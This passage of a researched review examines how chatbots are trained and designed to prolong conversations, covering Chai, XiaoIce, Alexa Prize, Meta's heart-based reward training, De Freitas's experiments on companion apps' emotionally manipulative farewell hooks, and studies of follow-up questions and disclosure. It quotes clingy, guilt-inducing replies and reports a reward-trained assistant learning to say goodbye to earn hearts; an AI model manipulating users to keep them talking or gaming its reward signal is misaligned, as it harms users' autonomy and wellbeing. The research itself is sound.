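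The training still favoured replies that kept people talking. Human raters scored possible replies from 0 (likely to end the conversation) to 2 (likely to drive it forward). In one example, a user complains of a stomach ache. Asking whether they have been drinking hot water scores 1, while "Come and talk to me, just distract yourself" scores 2. For comments on users' photos, Microsoft calculated the scores automatically from how often users had followed up on a comment. Chai later did much the same with replies.

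XiaoIce also had a component that looked for signs of boredom, such as "OK" or "I see", and changed the subject. In a month-long A/B test, the component added half a turn to the average session in XiaoIce's general chat. Zhou and colleagues give an example that is close to a gentle farewell hook. A user says he is going to bed, and XiaoIce tells him to go ahead but adds that it will see its idol, a pop singer, in its dreams. He asks about the singer, and they go on to talk about a song and a possible concert.

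Conversation length and the number of users did not always rise together. When Microsoft added a component to its chatbot that recognized and responded to users' emotions, turns per session on the social network Weibo did not change significantly, but the chatbot's active users there rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months.

The longest XiaoIce conversation in China lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and ran to 7,151 turns. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018), another paper on the system, presents such sessions as proof of its "value" to users in their daily lives. Zhou and colleagues, however, worried that users might become addicted to a companion with an impossibly perfect personality, or isolate themselves by talking to nobody else. They set a 30-minute timeout on each session to make people take breaks, even though Microsoft was trying to make conversations longer. They also suggested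 that XiaoIce could tell someone who starts a long conversation at 2 a.m. to go to bed.

### Twenty minutes with Alexa

Amazon made long conversations a public goal of the Alexa Prize, a contest it launched in 2016 in which university teams built chatbots for its voice assistant. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Khatri, Pan and colleagues, 2018) gives the aim as a coherent, engaging conversation of 20 minutes with a rating of at least 4 out of 5. The median conversation in 2018 lasted 2 minutes and 18 seconds. VentureBeat reported that conversations in the finals of the fourth contest averaged 12 minutes and 42 seconds, and quoted a description of average duration as "a consolidated indicator" of the teams' scientific advances. For the fifth contest, Amazon offered a $1 million research grant to the first team whose chatbot could keep at least two-thirds of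 its conversations in the finals going well for 20 minutes. Amazon Science reports that no team met this target.

Duration made more sense as a goal then than it would now. Those early chatbots often lost track of what was being discussed, so a 20-minute conversation was evidence of skill. Amazon also required a good rating, which gave teams a reason not to pad conversations. *Athena 2.0* (2021) describes how one team, when deciding which topics its chatbot should bring up, combined the two goals by multiplying the number of utterances in each conversation by the user's rating.

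*Let's Get Personal* (Bowden and Walker, 2023) describes a rare live test of questions, using the same chatbot, Athena. Three-quarters of users got a version that sometimes asked playful "would you rather" questions, such as whether they would rather own a lion or a gorilla, and the rest got a version without them. A second test did the same with open-ended hypothetical questions. Every version of Athena also asked plenty of other questions, so the tests show only the effect of adding one more kind.

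Conversations averaged 22.5 exchanges with the "would you rather" questions and 22.1 without them, and 21.9 with the hypotheticals and 21.0 without them. Either difference could easily be due to chance, and users' ratings were almost identical.

A fair comparison, between everyone who got each version of Athena, gives no clear sign that the new questions prolonged conversations. Bowden and Walker nevertheless report that the questions made conversations longer and better. They compared all the conversations in the other group with only those in which Athena had asked one of the new questions. Conversations with at least one "would you rather" question averaged 37 exchanges. But a conversation has to last a while before such a question comes up, so this method selects longer conversations even if the questions don't prolong them.

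### Suggested questions on WhatsApp

A chatbot can also prolong a conversation by suggesting questions for users to ask. *WaLLM* (Eltigani, Faisal and colleagues, 2025) describes a general assistant that researchers at Tufts University ran on WhatsApp. For each query, a model wrote six follow-up questions. Its instructions were to make the questions interesting, "with the goal to make them want to keep using the chatbot". Two questions had to go deeper into the topic, two had to move to a related one, and two had to introduce a new topic only loosely connected to the first. The instructions made no exception for users who already had what they needed. WaLLM was an academic project, so a developer doesn't need a commercial motive to write such instructions.

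Of the 96 users, 31 picked a suggestion at least once, but when suggestions were available, people chose one as their next action only 4.3% of the time. Eltigani and colleagues think that having to press a button and wait to see the suggestions put people off. Once people had asked to see them, they picked at least one 64% of the time, and 89% of their picks came from the first two questions shown. A closing invitation is more prominent because it is part of the reply and the user reads it without pressing anything, so WaLLM's 4.3% is a poor guide to how many people would answer one.

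WaLLM also sent everyone a "question of the day" for almost two months. About twice as many people used the service on days with a message as on days without one. However, the researchers didn't choose the days at random, and the messages went out while the service was still new. Of 47 users whose activity they examined closely, 33 used WaLLM for the last time during those two months. The messages may have brought people back for a day without keeping them as long-term users.

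### What developers have optimized since 2025

Chai's method rewards the next message, but developers can choose other signals. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model to predict which replies from its Meta AI assistant would get a heart emoji from the user. The paper lists continuing the conversation and returning the next day among the other signals a developer could use. Meta chose hearts partly because they were associated with retention. Users whose first-day feedback had a share of hearts ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is a correlation, and people who already liked the assistant probably gave more hearts and stayed longer.

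Meta then trained three versions of the assistant with different weights on hearts and tested them live, with at least a million prompts for each. The version with the heaviest weight got 28% more hearts than the version with no weight on them. Its tone also became more "positive and bubbly", and it scored lower on helpfulness and safety in tests before release.

When the researchers pushed this training too far, the assistant began to end conversations unnecessarily, with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give a heart as they finish a chat, so the assistant had apparently learned that saying goodbye led to hearts. Training on users' reactions can therefore make a chatbot prolong conversations too much or end them too soon, depending on which reaction the developer rewards.

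Some developers still aim to increase use. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a process for improving chatbots that the public already uses. The developers test every model update live for a week, comparing a random group of users on the new model with another on the old one. They judge success mainly by "engagement breadth" and "engagement depth". Depth is how much people use the chatbot, counting only those who use it at all. The developers also check for problems such as wrongly refused requests and ignored instructions.

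A more recent test suggests that a company can bring people back without taking up more of their time. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a live deployment in which a newly trained chatbot raised the share of users who returned the next day by about 2 percentage points, and within three days by about 3. The total time each user spent in conversation did not change. In simulated conversations, the scoring method behind the new version had led to more appreciation and agreement from users and less disagreement. That could mean that the chatbot had become more useful, or better at telling people what they wanted to hear.

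These papers cover particular products, so they can't establish what OpenAI or Google rewards when training its chatbots. They do show that developers can reward something other than the next reply, and that this choice changes how a chatbot behaves.

### Do people stay because they enjoy it?

Companies have financial reasons to want people to use their chatbots more. Irvine and colleagues call retention the measure that "commercial entities will often aim to optimise". Longer conversations can also lead directly to sales. Chai limited free users to 70 messages a day, and its records show a spike in conversations of exactly that length. Someone who reaches the limit mid-story has a reason to pay.

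Critics such as Kevin Systrom object that a company that trains for engagement will get it, whether or not it is good for the user. Some chatbot behavior associated with longer conversations is plainly undesirable. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, for example, reports that conversations in the logs it analyses tended to run longer after the chatbot had misrepresented itself as sentient. If the same pattern appeared in a company's training data, a reward model like Chai's would learn to give claims of sentience high scores.

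Heavy use may also lead to heavier use. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed 439 users of social chatbots and found that those who interacted more intensely at the start later used the chatbots more for companionship and told them more about themselves. It also links sustained companionship with chatbots to lower wellbeing, through less contact with other people. The researchers didn't assign anyone to use a chatbot, so growing loneliness may instead have led people to use chatbots more. But if even part of the link is causal, a company could be making its users worse off while the numbers it tracks improve.

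Defenders usually reply that people stay because they enjoy the conversation. Irvine and colleagues argue that a social chatbot's purpose is to entertain, and people don't think worse of a novel because they can't put it down. Users can close the app whenever they like. Some also want the chatbot to ask more questions. When Athena asked people how it could be more interesting, several told it to ask about their lives, and one said, "ask me personal questions".

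Retention at Chai rose most when the reward model also considered whether users accepted the replies, which suggests that people came back partly because they liked what they got. Companion chatbots are also not always hard to give up. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, people gave up the chatbot more readily than word games.

Retention is better evidence than session length that people value a chatbot. Someone still using an app after a month has had many chances to leave, whereas someone who answers one more question at midnight may just be polite. People can also stay without enjoying themselves, so researchers who study farewell hooks (messages that try to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye) measure enjoyment separately. Even enjoyment doesn't rule out harm, as Amanda Rose's findings on co-rumination (dwelling on problems together) among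 schoolgirls suggest.

A company could directly test whether a chatbot that keeps more users is also better for them by measuring wellbeing alongside use. Chai followed random groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days. It could also have asked a few hundred people in each group how they were sleeping, how lonely they felt and how often they saw their friends.

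## Experiments on chatbots that delay a goodbye

Chai and Microsoft measured how long people kept talking to a chatbot, but not why. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues looked for the reasons by studying what happens just after a user says goodbye. In their 2025 working paper, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, they counted how often people say goodbye to chatbots, recorded how companion apps reply, and tested some of those replies on paid participants.

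### How often people say goodbye

Most people leave a chatbot without saying goodbye. Between 11% and 20% of users said goodbye explicitly, depending on the data set, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). The working paper's discussion gives a figure of nearly a quarter for users of three apps. Users said goodbye much more often after long conversations, and on some apps they did so more than half the time.

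Farewell hooks reach fewer users than invitations to keep talking at the end of every reply, because only a minority of users say goodbye. But that minority includes many of the people who have talked longest. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that a goodbye gives the app "a voluntary signal that you're about to leave", which a company that earns money from engagement will be tempted to use. People also find it rude to leave while someone is still talking to them, and many are just as polite to a chatbot.

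### How six apps replied

The researchers tested five popular companion apps (PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI and Chai) and Flourish, an app designed for mental health and wellness. A GPT model simulated the user and chatted casually until the companion had replied four times. The researchers then sent a stock goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and saved the reply. They did this 200 times per app, with a new account or a fresh conversation each time so that earlier chats would not affect the result. The paper's summary describes these as 1,200 "real farewells", although only the apps' replies were real and the departing user was simulated.

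Two of the researchers read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics.

| Tactic | What the chatbot does | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that being left will hurt it | 21.1% |
| Pressure to respond | Presses the user with questions | 19.8% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will get by staying | 15.5% |
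| Restraint | Describes holding the user back, or refuses permission to go | 13.4% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3.2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics. The fear-of-missing-out replies answer a goodbye with a teaser. In one, the companion mentions a selfie it took that day and asks if the user wants to see it.

PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish used none in 200 attempts. The study's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish lowers it to 31%.

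Chai's rate of replies that try to keep users from leaving is surprisingly low, given that the company had trained a reward model on whether users kept writing. Training for longer chats evidently doesn't always lead to a high rate of such replies, though Chai may have changed its methods since it published them in 2023.

Flourish shows that a company can build a chatbot that doesn't try to stop users from leaving. The audit can't show why the other apps behave differently. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, so some of the attempts to keep users talking may have come from a character's possessive personality rather than from instructions about goodbyes.

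### Fifteen minutes with Jessie

To test whether the hooks work, De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment in May 2025 with 1,161 adults, whose average age was 42. Each received $3 to chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. When the time was up, a pop-up told participants that they would now send a farewell. They picked one of three messages, such as "I'm going to head off now", and sent it. They already knew that after Jessie's answer they could stop or keep chatting for as long as they wanted.

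The researchers randomly assigned each person one of six answers, either a plain goodbye or one of five hooks based on the audit. In every group, a prominent button for ending the conversation then appeared, and anyone who pressed it had to confirm. People who stayed could chat for up to ten more minutes. The table shows how much people in each group wrote and how long they stayed, on average, after Jessie's answer.

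| Jessie's answer to the goodbye | Messages | Words | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye: "Goodbye and take care. I hope you have a calm and peaceful day" | 0.23 | 2.5 | 16 |
| Emotional neglect: "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 9.9 | 42 |
| Premature exit: "You're leaving already?", followed by a protest that the two had only begun to get acquainted | 0.98 | 10.5 | 43 |
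| Pressure to respond: "You're just going to leave?", followed by a complaint about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 13.8 | 55 |
| Restraint: grabs the user by the arm and says "No, you're not going" | 1.59 | 16.1 | 63 |
| Fear of missing out: "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 17.4 | 98 |

All five tactics tested outperformed the plain goodbye on all three measures, by margins far too large to be due to chance. The Harvard Gazette reports that all six tactics worked, but the experiment did not test the sixth, ignoring the goodbye.

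The study's best-known result is that hooks raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The researchers seem to have counted only the increase. People sent an average of 3.60 messages after the teaser and 0.23 after a plain goodbye. The increase of 3.37 is 14.7 times the plain-goodbye average, while the ratio of the two averages is 15.7. Dividing the increase by the plain-goodbye average also gives about 6 for words and 5 for seconds, which match the other multiples in the paper.

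These multiples overstate the effect, because people who got a plain goodbye wrote almost nothing. The teaser kept people in the conversation for an extra 82 seconds on average, and the other hooks for 26 to 47 seconds. People who got the teaser also wrote only about five words per message, compared with nine to eleven after the other hooks. So although they sent by far the most messages, they wrote only slightly more text in total than people whose chatbot pretended to grab their arm.

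Random assignment makes the comparison between Jessie's answers fair, but the goodbye was artificial. Participants said it because of a pop-up instruction, and some may have been happy to keep chatting. Others may have wanted to get to their next paid task, which would make the hooks look weaker than they are. The researchers paid participants 17 cents for each extra minute, but didn't tell them until afterwards so that nobody would stay for the money.

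The experiment also provides little evidence about the ordinary closing invitation. Two of the hooks contain questions about the user's departure, but none contains a question about what the person had been discussing. In the example of the woman who quarrelled with her sister, the chatbot asked, "What do you think hurt you most about what she said?" De Freitas and colleagues did not test a question like that, either when the user was leaving or at any other point. They compared whole messages that differed in warmth, neediness and politeness as well as in whether they included a question.

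Jessie continued to reply to people who wrote back after its first message, and in at least one conversation it kept pleading, with lines such as "Don't I matter to you at all?" Some of the users' extra messages were therefore responses to further pressure.

### Curiosity, anger and politeness

After the chat, participants rated how they had felt on reading Jessie's answer. They used 100-point scales for curiosity, anger, guilt and enjoyment. The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of an effect passes through something else, such as a feeling:

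indirect effect = a × b

Here *a* is how much more of the feeling people reported after a hook than after a plain goodbye. The second term, *b*, is how much engagement rose with each extra point of that feeling among people who received the same answer. If a hook makes people angrier but angry people write no more than calm ones, *b* is zero and anger explains none of the hook's effect on engagement.

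Curiosity helped explain the teaser's effect on all three measures of engagement. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after every hook, but not the extra time, which suggests that annoyed people replied sharply and quickly, then left. Psychologists use the term "reactance" for this kind of resistance to an attempt at control. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects.

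The enjoyment result matters most because defenders of long conversations usually argue that people stay for pleasure. However, the questionnaire measured whether participants expected continuing to be fun or pleasant, not whether they enjoyed the extra minutes. Participants also completed it after the chat, so someone who had stayed another five minutes might have inferred from staying that they had been curious.

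The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which someone had sent at least one more message, 50 for each hook, and coded them for four kinds of response, which could overlap. People repeated that they were leaving in 75% of these conversations, were polite about it in 43%, showed curiosity in 31%, and reacted badly in 15%.

Much of what the experiment recorded as engagement was people trying a second time to leave. Engagement was measured by counting messages, and "I really have to go" adds as much to that count as "Tell me more" does.

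Responses depended heavily on the hook. Everyone in the sample showed curiosity after the teaser, typically with a reply like "Sure what is it?" That is almost the only natural reply to someone who has one more thing to say, so it may reflect manners as much as interest. Pretending to grab the user drew the most hostility, and a third of people reacted badly. One asked, "Are you threatening me?" Yet 44% of those who answered it were polite, and one offered to come back after eight that evening. More than half of those who answered the message "I exist solely for you" were also polite. One participant who faced repeated pleading kept reassuring Jessie even after making it clear that they were leaving.

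### Five minutes or fifteen

In June 2025, De Freitas and colleagues tested whether people are more susceptible to a hook once they have got to know a chatbot. They studied 1,160 people, chosen to be representative of US adults. Half talked to the companion for 5 minutes and half for 15. Within each half, some then got the plain goodbye and others got the teaser.

The teaser again produced more messages, more words and a longer stay, and the length of the earlier conversation made no detectable difference. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that "no one should feel like they're immune". The experiment doesn't establish that, because an average increase doesn't show that everyone responded. It does show that a teaser can work on people who have used a chatbot for only five minutes and have no attachment to it.

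The teaser made people more curious about what came next, but it did not make them expect to enjoy the conversation more. After the 15-minute chat, people who got the teaser rated their expected enjoyment of continuing at 57 out of 100, and those who got the plain goodbye rated it at 58. The curiosity ratings were 68 and 52.

Curiosity explains only a small part of the effect, however. A 15-point rise in curiosity, at roughly 0.016 extra messages per point, accounts for about a quarter of a message. The same teaser added more than three messages in the first experiment. If its effect was similar here, more than nine-tenths of it came from something other than curiosity as the questionnaire measured it. Habit and politeness are plausible explanations, but the researchers measured neither on a scale. People who were more curious also tended to expect more enjoyment (a correlation of .74), which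 makes it hard to separate the influence of the two.

Adding ten minutes of small talk tests only a narrow range of familiarity. The researchers had expected guilt to have little effect with a stranger, and they suggest that guilt appeals might work better in a long relationship. Some users are far more attached to their companions than any participant was to Jessie. HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, a summary of a later paper by De Freitas, describes a study in which Replika users rated themselves closer to their companion than to anyone they knew except a family member. De Freitas argues there that such users can come to feel responsible for the companion's feelings. They may find "Please don't leave, I need you!" much harder to dismiss. The young adults who told Chen and Hiniker about companions that begged would probably agree.

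These experiments cannot show whether repeated hooks make users emotionally dependent. Each participant encountered a hook only once, and the researchers measured behavior for at most ten minutes afterward. They didn't ask participants about loneliness or whether they missed the chatbot the next day. They studied only adults, and they suggest further research on adolescents and long-term use.

### What a hook costs the company

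A company whose chatbot delays a goodbye may lose the user later. To estimate that risk, the researchers ran a third experiment in which 1,137 people read a two-line exchange instead of chatting. In the exchange, a user of an invented app, Companiona, says "I'm going to head off now" and the companion answers with either a hook or a neutral reply. Participants then rated, again on 100-point scales, whether they would stop using such an app or warn others about it, and whether the company should be liable.

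The two most aggressive hooks increased the intention to quit, which averaged 74 after the pretend grab and 70 after "I exist solely for you", compared with 46 after the neutral reply. Both also made people much more inclined to warn others and to think the company deserved to be sued. Pressure to respond raised the intention to quit to 60. The premature-exit message had little effect except on the liability rating, which rose from 58 to 66.

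The experiment found no sign that the teaser hurt the company. Intention to quit was 43, slightly lower than after the neutral reply, and willingness to warn others was the same after both. The teaser might have looked worse next to a friendly goodbye. In the first experiment Jessie had wished people a calm and peaceful day, but here the researchers changed the neutral reply to "Okay. That's all for now", which is rather cold for a companion. Participants were also reacting to a few words from a fictional company, and people who say they would quit an app don't always do it.

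De Freitas's explanation is that people are bad at noticing this kind of manipulation. He told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that unnoticed tactics are "particularly pernicious" because users don't know they are being influenced. His own data complicate this a little, because participants rated the teaser as significantly more manipulative than the neutral reply. Many therefore noticed something but may not have minded.

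Recognising the manipulation seems to help users resist it. An updated abstract of the study reports that curiosity does less to keep people talking when they perceive an intent to manipulate, a finding that is not in the 2025 paper. Harvard published the abstract for a talk in April 2026, and HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) repeats it for an August webinar. The abstract doesn't give the size of the effect, so it is unclear how much recognising "one more thing" as a trick protects a user.

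Teasers kept people chatting longest and annoyed them least, so a company that chose its tactics by results would use them. Yet only about 6% of replies to a goodbye from the five companion apps in the audit contained a teaser, while emotional neglect and restraint, the two tactics most likely to drive users away, each appeared about as often or more. This looks more like chatbots playing clingy characters than companies carefully optimizing the goodbye. A company that started testing its farewells could therefore make them considerably more effective and harder for users to object to.

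## Experiments on whether more questions bring better disclosure

In De Freitas's experiment, the people who stayed to hear "one more thing" wrote very short messages, so a chatbot can keep someone typing without getting much disclosure. A question about what the user has been discussing might draw out more. Researchers who use chatbots as interviewers have tested this because they need good answers as well as long ones.

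Suppose the woman who quarrelled with her sister answers the question about what hurt her most. Her answer is long if she tells the whole story again. It is specific if she repeats her sister's words, "You only ring when you want something", and deep if she admits that she fears they are true. It is truthful if that is what hurt her most, and not something she came up with because the chatbot asked. It benefits her if it makes tomorrow's call easier, which even a long, specific, deep and truthful answer may not do.

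### A chatbot against a web form

Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, asked American video game players what they thought of two game trailers. An ordinary web form collected 300 completed surveys and a chatbot collected 282. Both used the same questions, with the same wording and order, but the chatbot also responded to answers by praising people, asking them why, and urging them to go on. If someone had no opinion, it could reply, "I'm pretty sure you have some valuable input. Please do share."

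Two researchers who didn't know which survey an answer came from rated the answers to nine questions. They gave each answer 0 to 2 points for relevance, clarity and specificity, then combined the scores:

response quality index = Σ (relevance × clarity × specificity)

An answer like "I love it, it looks interesting" is clear and relevant but scores zero for specificity, and because the scores are multiplied, it adds nothing to the total. The index averaged 27.3 for the chatbot surveys and 21.7 for the forms, a difference of 26%.

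A second measure, informativeness, estimates how much information the words carry:

informativeness = Σ log₂(1 / F(word))

F is how often the word occurs in ordinary English. A word that makes up one in every 16 words adds 4 bits, and one that makes up one in 1,024 adds 10. Rare words add more bits, but every word adds some, so longer answers nearly always score higher. People gave the chatbot 39% more information by this measure, but they also wrote 41% more words (90 on average, compared with 64), so the information per word was about the same. The quality index is better evidence that the chatbot improved the answers, because padding doesn't raise it.

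The chatbot survey took longer, averaging 24 minutes compared with 18. Yet across all participants, time spent barely correlated with the informativeness, relevance, clarity or specificity of answers (0.06 at most). This is evidence against treating a long session as a sign of a deep conversation.

People also told the chatbot more about themselves. When asked to introduce themselves, they mentioned an average of 5.2 kinds of personal information to the chatbot and 3.6 on the form. This was the first question in the survey, so follow-ups to earlier answers can't explain the difference. Xiao and colleagues suspect that people were returning a courtesy, since the chatbot had just introduced itself.

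The experiment tested the whole chatbot, including its praise and jokes, so it can't show how much the follow-up questions contributed. Four of the seven researchers worked for Juji, the company that makes the chatbot. The results also cover only people who finished the survey. Of the eligible people who opened it, 54% finished with the chatbot and 24% with the form, so the two groups may have differed in patience or interest.

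Xiao and colleagues did not measure truthfulness directly, because they could not check what people said. But both groups gave the trailers nearly identical ratings, which suggests that the friendly chatbot did not make people rate the games more favorably. The researchers also did not test whether answering benefited the participants, whose answers were for a market research firm. Many participants enjoyed the conversation, though, and one wrote, "i wish it didnt have to end".

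### Which follow-up questions work

Jacobsen, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys*, compared four kinds of follow-up, which interviewers call probes. Sixty-four people talked to a chatbot about stress caused by technology, 16 with each kind of probe. If someone said that technology can be stressful, the chatbot could respond in one of these ways:

| Probe | What the chatbot asks for |
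|---|---|
| Descriptive | What the person was doing when they felt stressed |
| Idiographic | A recent example |
| Clarifying | What "stressful" means to them |
| Explanatory | Why they believe technology can be stressful |

Asking for an example worked best overall, producing more relevant, specific and clear answers than asking why, which did worst. Everyone got follow-up questions, so the experiment can't show whether asking them is better than asking none.

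The poor result for "why" is surprising because Xiao and colleagues found that asking people why they gave a trailer a certain score drew some of the best answers in their game survey. The most likely explanation is repetition. Xiao and colleagues asked for that reason once per trailer, while the chatbot in the stress study kept asking for reasons. People who got explanatory probes rated it 6.3 out of 7 for repetitiveness, while those who got clarifying probes rated it 4.6.

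Across all four groups, 15 people complained of repetition. One found the questions interesting a couple of times, but then the chatbot seemed to return to the same line of questioning. Ten people said they would have preferred ordinary open-ended questions, and two of them mentioned that it was hard to know when to stop. Only two said this, but participants had been told to type "goodbye" when they had nothing more to share, an instruction that users of a general assistant don't get.

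Participants gave 581 answers to follow-up questions in the first part of the survey, about their own experiences, 422 in the second, about what they wanted from technology, and 284 in the third, about an Apple feature that silences notifications. Their answers in the last two parts were also less specific and less informative. Tiredness may explain some of this, but people may also have less to say about a phone setting than about their own lives. Xiao and colleagues saw no such decline over a 20-minute survey, but their chatbot kept moving to new questions.

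More than half of the 64 participants still said the follow-ups helped them answer, and 38 preferred the chatbot to open-ended questions. One person said it "made me go into more detail than I normally would have". Another began by calling technology an escape and, several questions later, remarked on how hard it is to escape from technology. That person seems to have noticed something new by talking, which is the kind of benefit defenders of closing invitations have in mind.

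### Listening without asking more

Good listeners can also get people to talk without any follow-up questions. In *A Robot That Listens*, Tran, Cha and Jeong (2025) tested this with a robot that asked everyone the same nine questions, taken from Arthur Aron's procedure for making strangers feel close. The early ones were casual, such as "Would you like to be famous?", and later ones asked about the person's most terrible memory and whose death in the family would disturb them most.

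The researchers analysed 60 conversations, 20 in each of three randomly assigned groups. In one group, the robot only asked the questions. In another, it also reacted while people spoke, with sounds like "oh wow!" or "oh no…". In the third, it made these sounds and, after each answer, reflected back what the person had said and felt. The researchers instructed the model behind the robot not to ask any questions in these reflections.

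People talked much more to the robot that reflected. The researchers counted a median of 249 utterances with plain questions, 499.5 with the added sounds, and 625.5 with both the sounds and reflections. Only the difference between the first and last of these was statistically significant.

Although people said two and a half times as much to the attentive robot, the effect on depth was much less certain and at most slight. An AI model rated every answer from 1 to 3 for how much information, thought and feeling it revealed, and its ratings agreed fairly well with those of two people on a sample. A standard comparison of the three groups found no significant difference on any rating. A second test looked for a steady rise from the plainest robot to the most attentive, and found barely significant ones for information and feelings (p = .049 and .046).

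Participants rated the attentive robot 3.4 out of 4 for listening, compared with 2.5 for the plain one. But they didn't feel closer to it, and the median closeness rating was 2 out of 7 in every group. One person praised the attentive robot for "asking insightful questions", even though it asked the same nine questions as the others.

This fits the advice in motivational interviewing to rely more on reflections than on questions, but Tran and colleagues didn't test a robot that asked follow-up questions, so they can't say which works better.

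### Three, five or seven questions before an answer

*How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment that comes closest to varying the number of questions. The researchers gave 24 people questions from the AskReddit forum to put to two chatbots built on GPT-4. One answered immediately. The other first asked three, five or seven clarifying questions, depending on the group, and was instructed not to reveal how many it would ask.

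Half of the forum questions were ones people like to talk through, such as what to do when you feel lost in life or which vacuum cleaner to buy. The rest, such as what a newsstand is, called for a quick answer. Participants rated their satisfaction, and paid raters later read the conversations and judged how helpful the chatbot had been. The scores in the table are averages out of 5.

| Clarifying questions | Satisfaction, questions to talk through | Satisfaction, quick questions | Raters' view of helpfulness, questions to talk through |
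|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.64 | 4.36 | 3.96 |
| Three | 3.44 | 4.13 | 4.00 |
| Five | 3.57 | 4.20 | 4.08 |
| Seven | 4.33 | 4.17 | 3.89 |

When people asked questions worth talking through, they were most satisfied after seven clarifying questions, a statistically significant improvement over getting an immediate answer. But they were no more satisfied after three or five clarifying questions than after none. When people asked quick questions, clarifying questions did not increase their satisfaction.

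The outside raters disagreed with the participants about the value of asking seven questions. They found the chatbot significantly less helpful after seven questions than after five, and more repetitive after seven than after three. Participants may have enjoyed the attention, or felt that an answer they had worked for must be good, while the raters saw only the text. The score of 4.33 could also be a fluke, since it came from only 12 conversations. In pilot sessions, asking ten or more questions made the study last over an hour and a half and tired people out.

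The chatbots asked their clarifying questions before answering, not as closing invitations to keep talking, and used the replies to tailor their answers. They ran on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but participants weren't doing their jobs or discussing their own troubles. The experiment therefore gives some evidence about how many questions people will put up with to get a better answer, but little about how many would help someone who is upset.

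### Personal questions over days and weeks

The timing of a personal question can matter even when the number of questions stays the same. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025), 127 adults talked to a chatbot twice, about a day apart. It asked four questions about loneliness and relationships in one conversation and four about hobbies and tastes in the other, and the order of the conversations was random. The chatbot introduced itself to half the participants as a companion that would remember them, and to the rest as a friendly stranger that would forget them.

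When the loneliness questions came first, people felt less comfortable with the companion (5.2 out of 7) than with the stranger (5.9). When the hobby questions came first, that gap disappeared, and people enjoyed the later conversation about loneliness more with the companion. One participant who had started with loneliness would have been more willing to share if the chatbot had opened with less personal questions. Altman and Taylor's theory of gradual disclosure would predict this.

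Cox and colleagues asked people how honest they had been, and the average rating was above 6 out of 7 in every group. They also counted the words in the answers and found no significant differences between groups. They deliberately didn't read the answers, so they can't say whether people who felt comfortable disclosed anything deeper.

Yun and colleagues asked the 22 people who had talked to their chatbot Day for a month who they felt was steering the conversation. Day's probing bothered some of them, but they kept using the chatbot. The study required only 40 minutes of conversation, and people averaged 3.4 hours.

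Some participants found ways to take control. One woman ignored Day's questions and asked her own, so that "he would work for me, not me for him". Eight participants deliberately limited what they told it. Another, who felt uncomfortable talking to an AI, suspected that her short answers gave Day little to respond to. Thirteen became more forthcoming when Day remembered details from earlier chats, which suggests that showing attention to what someone has said can encourage disclosure as much as asking more questions.

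After the researchers revealed Day's instructions, 12 of the 22 people wanted to set limits themselves, such as telling it to "stop digging so deep on days I'm tired". A chatbot that ends every turn with an invitation does not adjust for such days. However, Yun and colleagues studied people's sense of control and did not rate the quality of what they disclosed.

Yun and colleagues summarise evidence from research on longer use that people disclose more deeply to a chatbot that reveals things about itself, and that they enjoy it more and feel closer to it over time.

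### Details people might rather have withheld

Follow-up questions can also draw out unnecessary information. Some players in the survey about game trailers told the chatbot where they lived and what job they did. Xiao and colleagues warn that even a chatbot designed with good intentions may collect sensitive details it doesn't need, and suggest that it could tell people to leave out identifying information.

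In *Disclose with Care*, Li, Xiao and Li (2026) tested a way for people to take such details back. They had a chatbot interview 188 people about using AI in job interviews, including any use they had hidden. The researchers instructed the chatbot to "elicit a concrete personal story", and it couldn't move to the next topic until a second model judged that it had covered the required follow-ups. Participants could still skip a question.

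Afterwards, one group submitted their transcripts unchanged, another could edit them freely, and a third could edit them with help from an AI model. The model highlighted details such as names, places and dates, and gave the option of replacing them with a label or vaguer wording, such as "local school district" for "Lincoln School District".

People who got this help removed 41.2% of the identifying details. Those who edited freely ended up with 2.6% more than they started with, because many used the chance to correct or expand their answers. Ratings for relevance, clarity and specificity did not drop significantly in the group with AI help, which suggests that many of the identifying details had added little to the quality of the answers.

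People may have accepted the suggestions just because the software made them, so the edits aren't clear evidence that they regretted four in ten of the details they had given. Everyone who edited a transcript also agreed to let the researchers keep the original, which makes strong regret unlikely. Since every participant was asked the same follow-up questions, the experiment can't show how many of the details those questions drew out. It does show that many people will remove identifying details when software points them out, and that few will do so unprompted. The groups reported a similar sense of control over their privacy, so that feeling is a poor guide to how much people have revealed.

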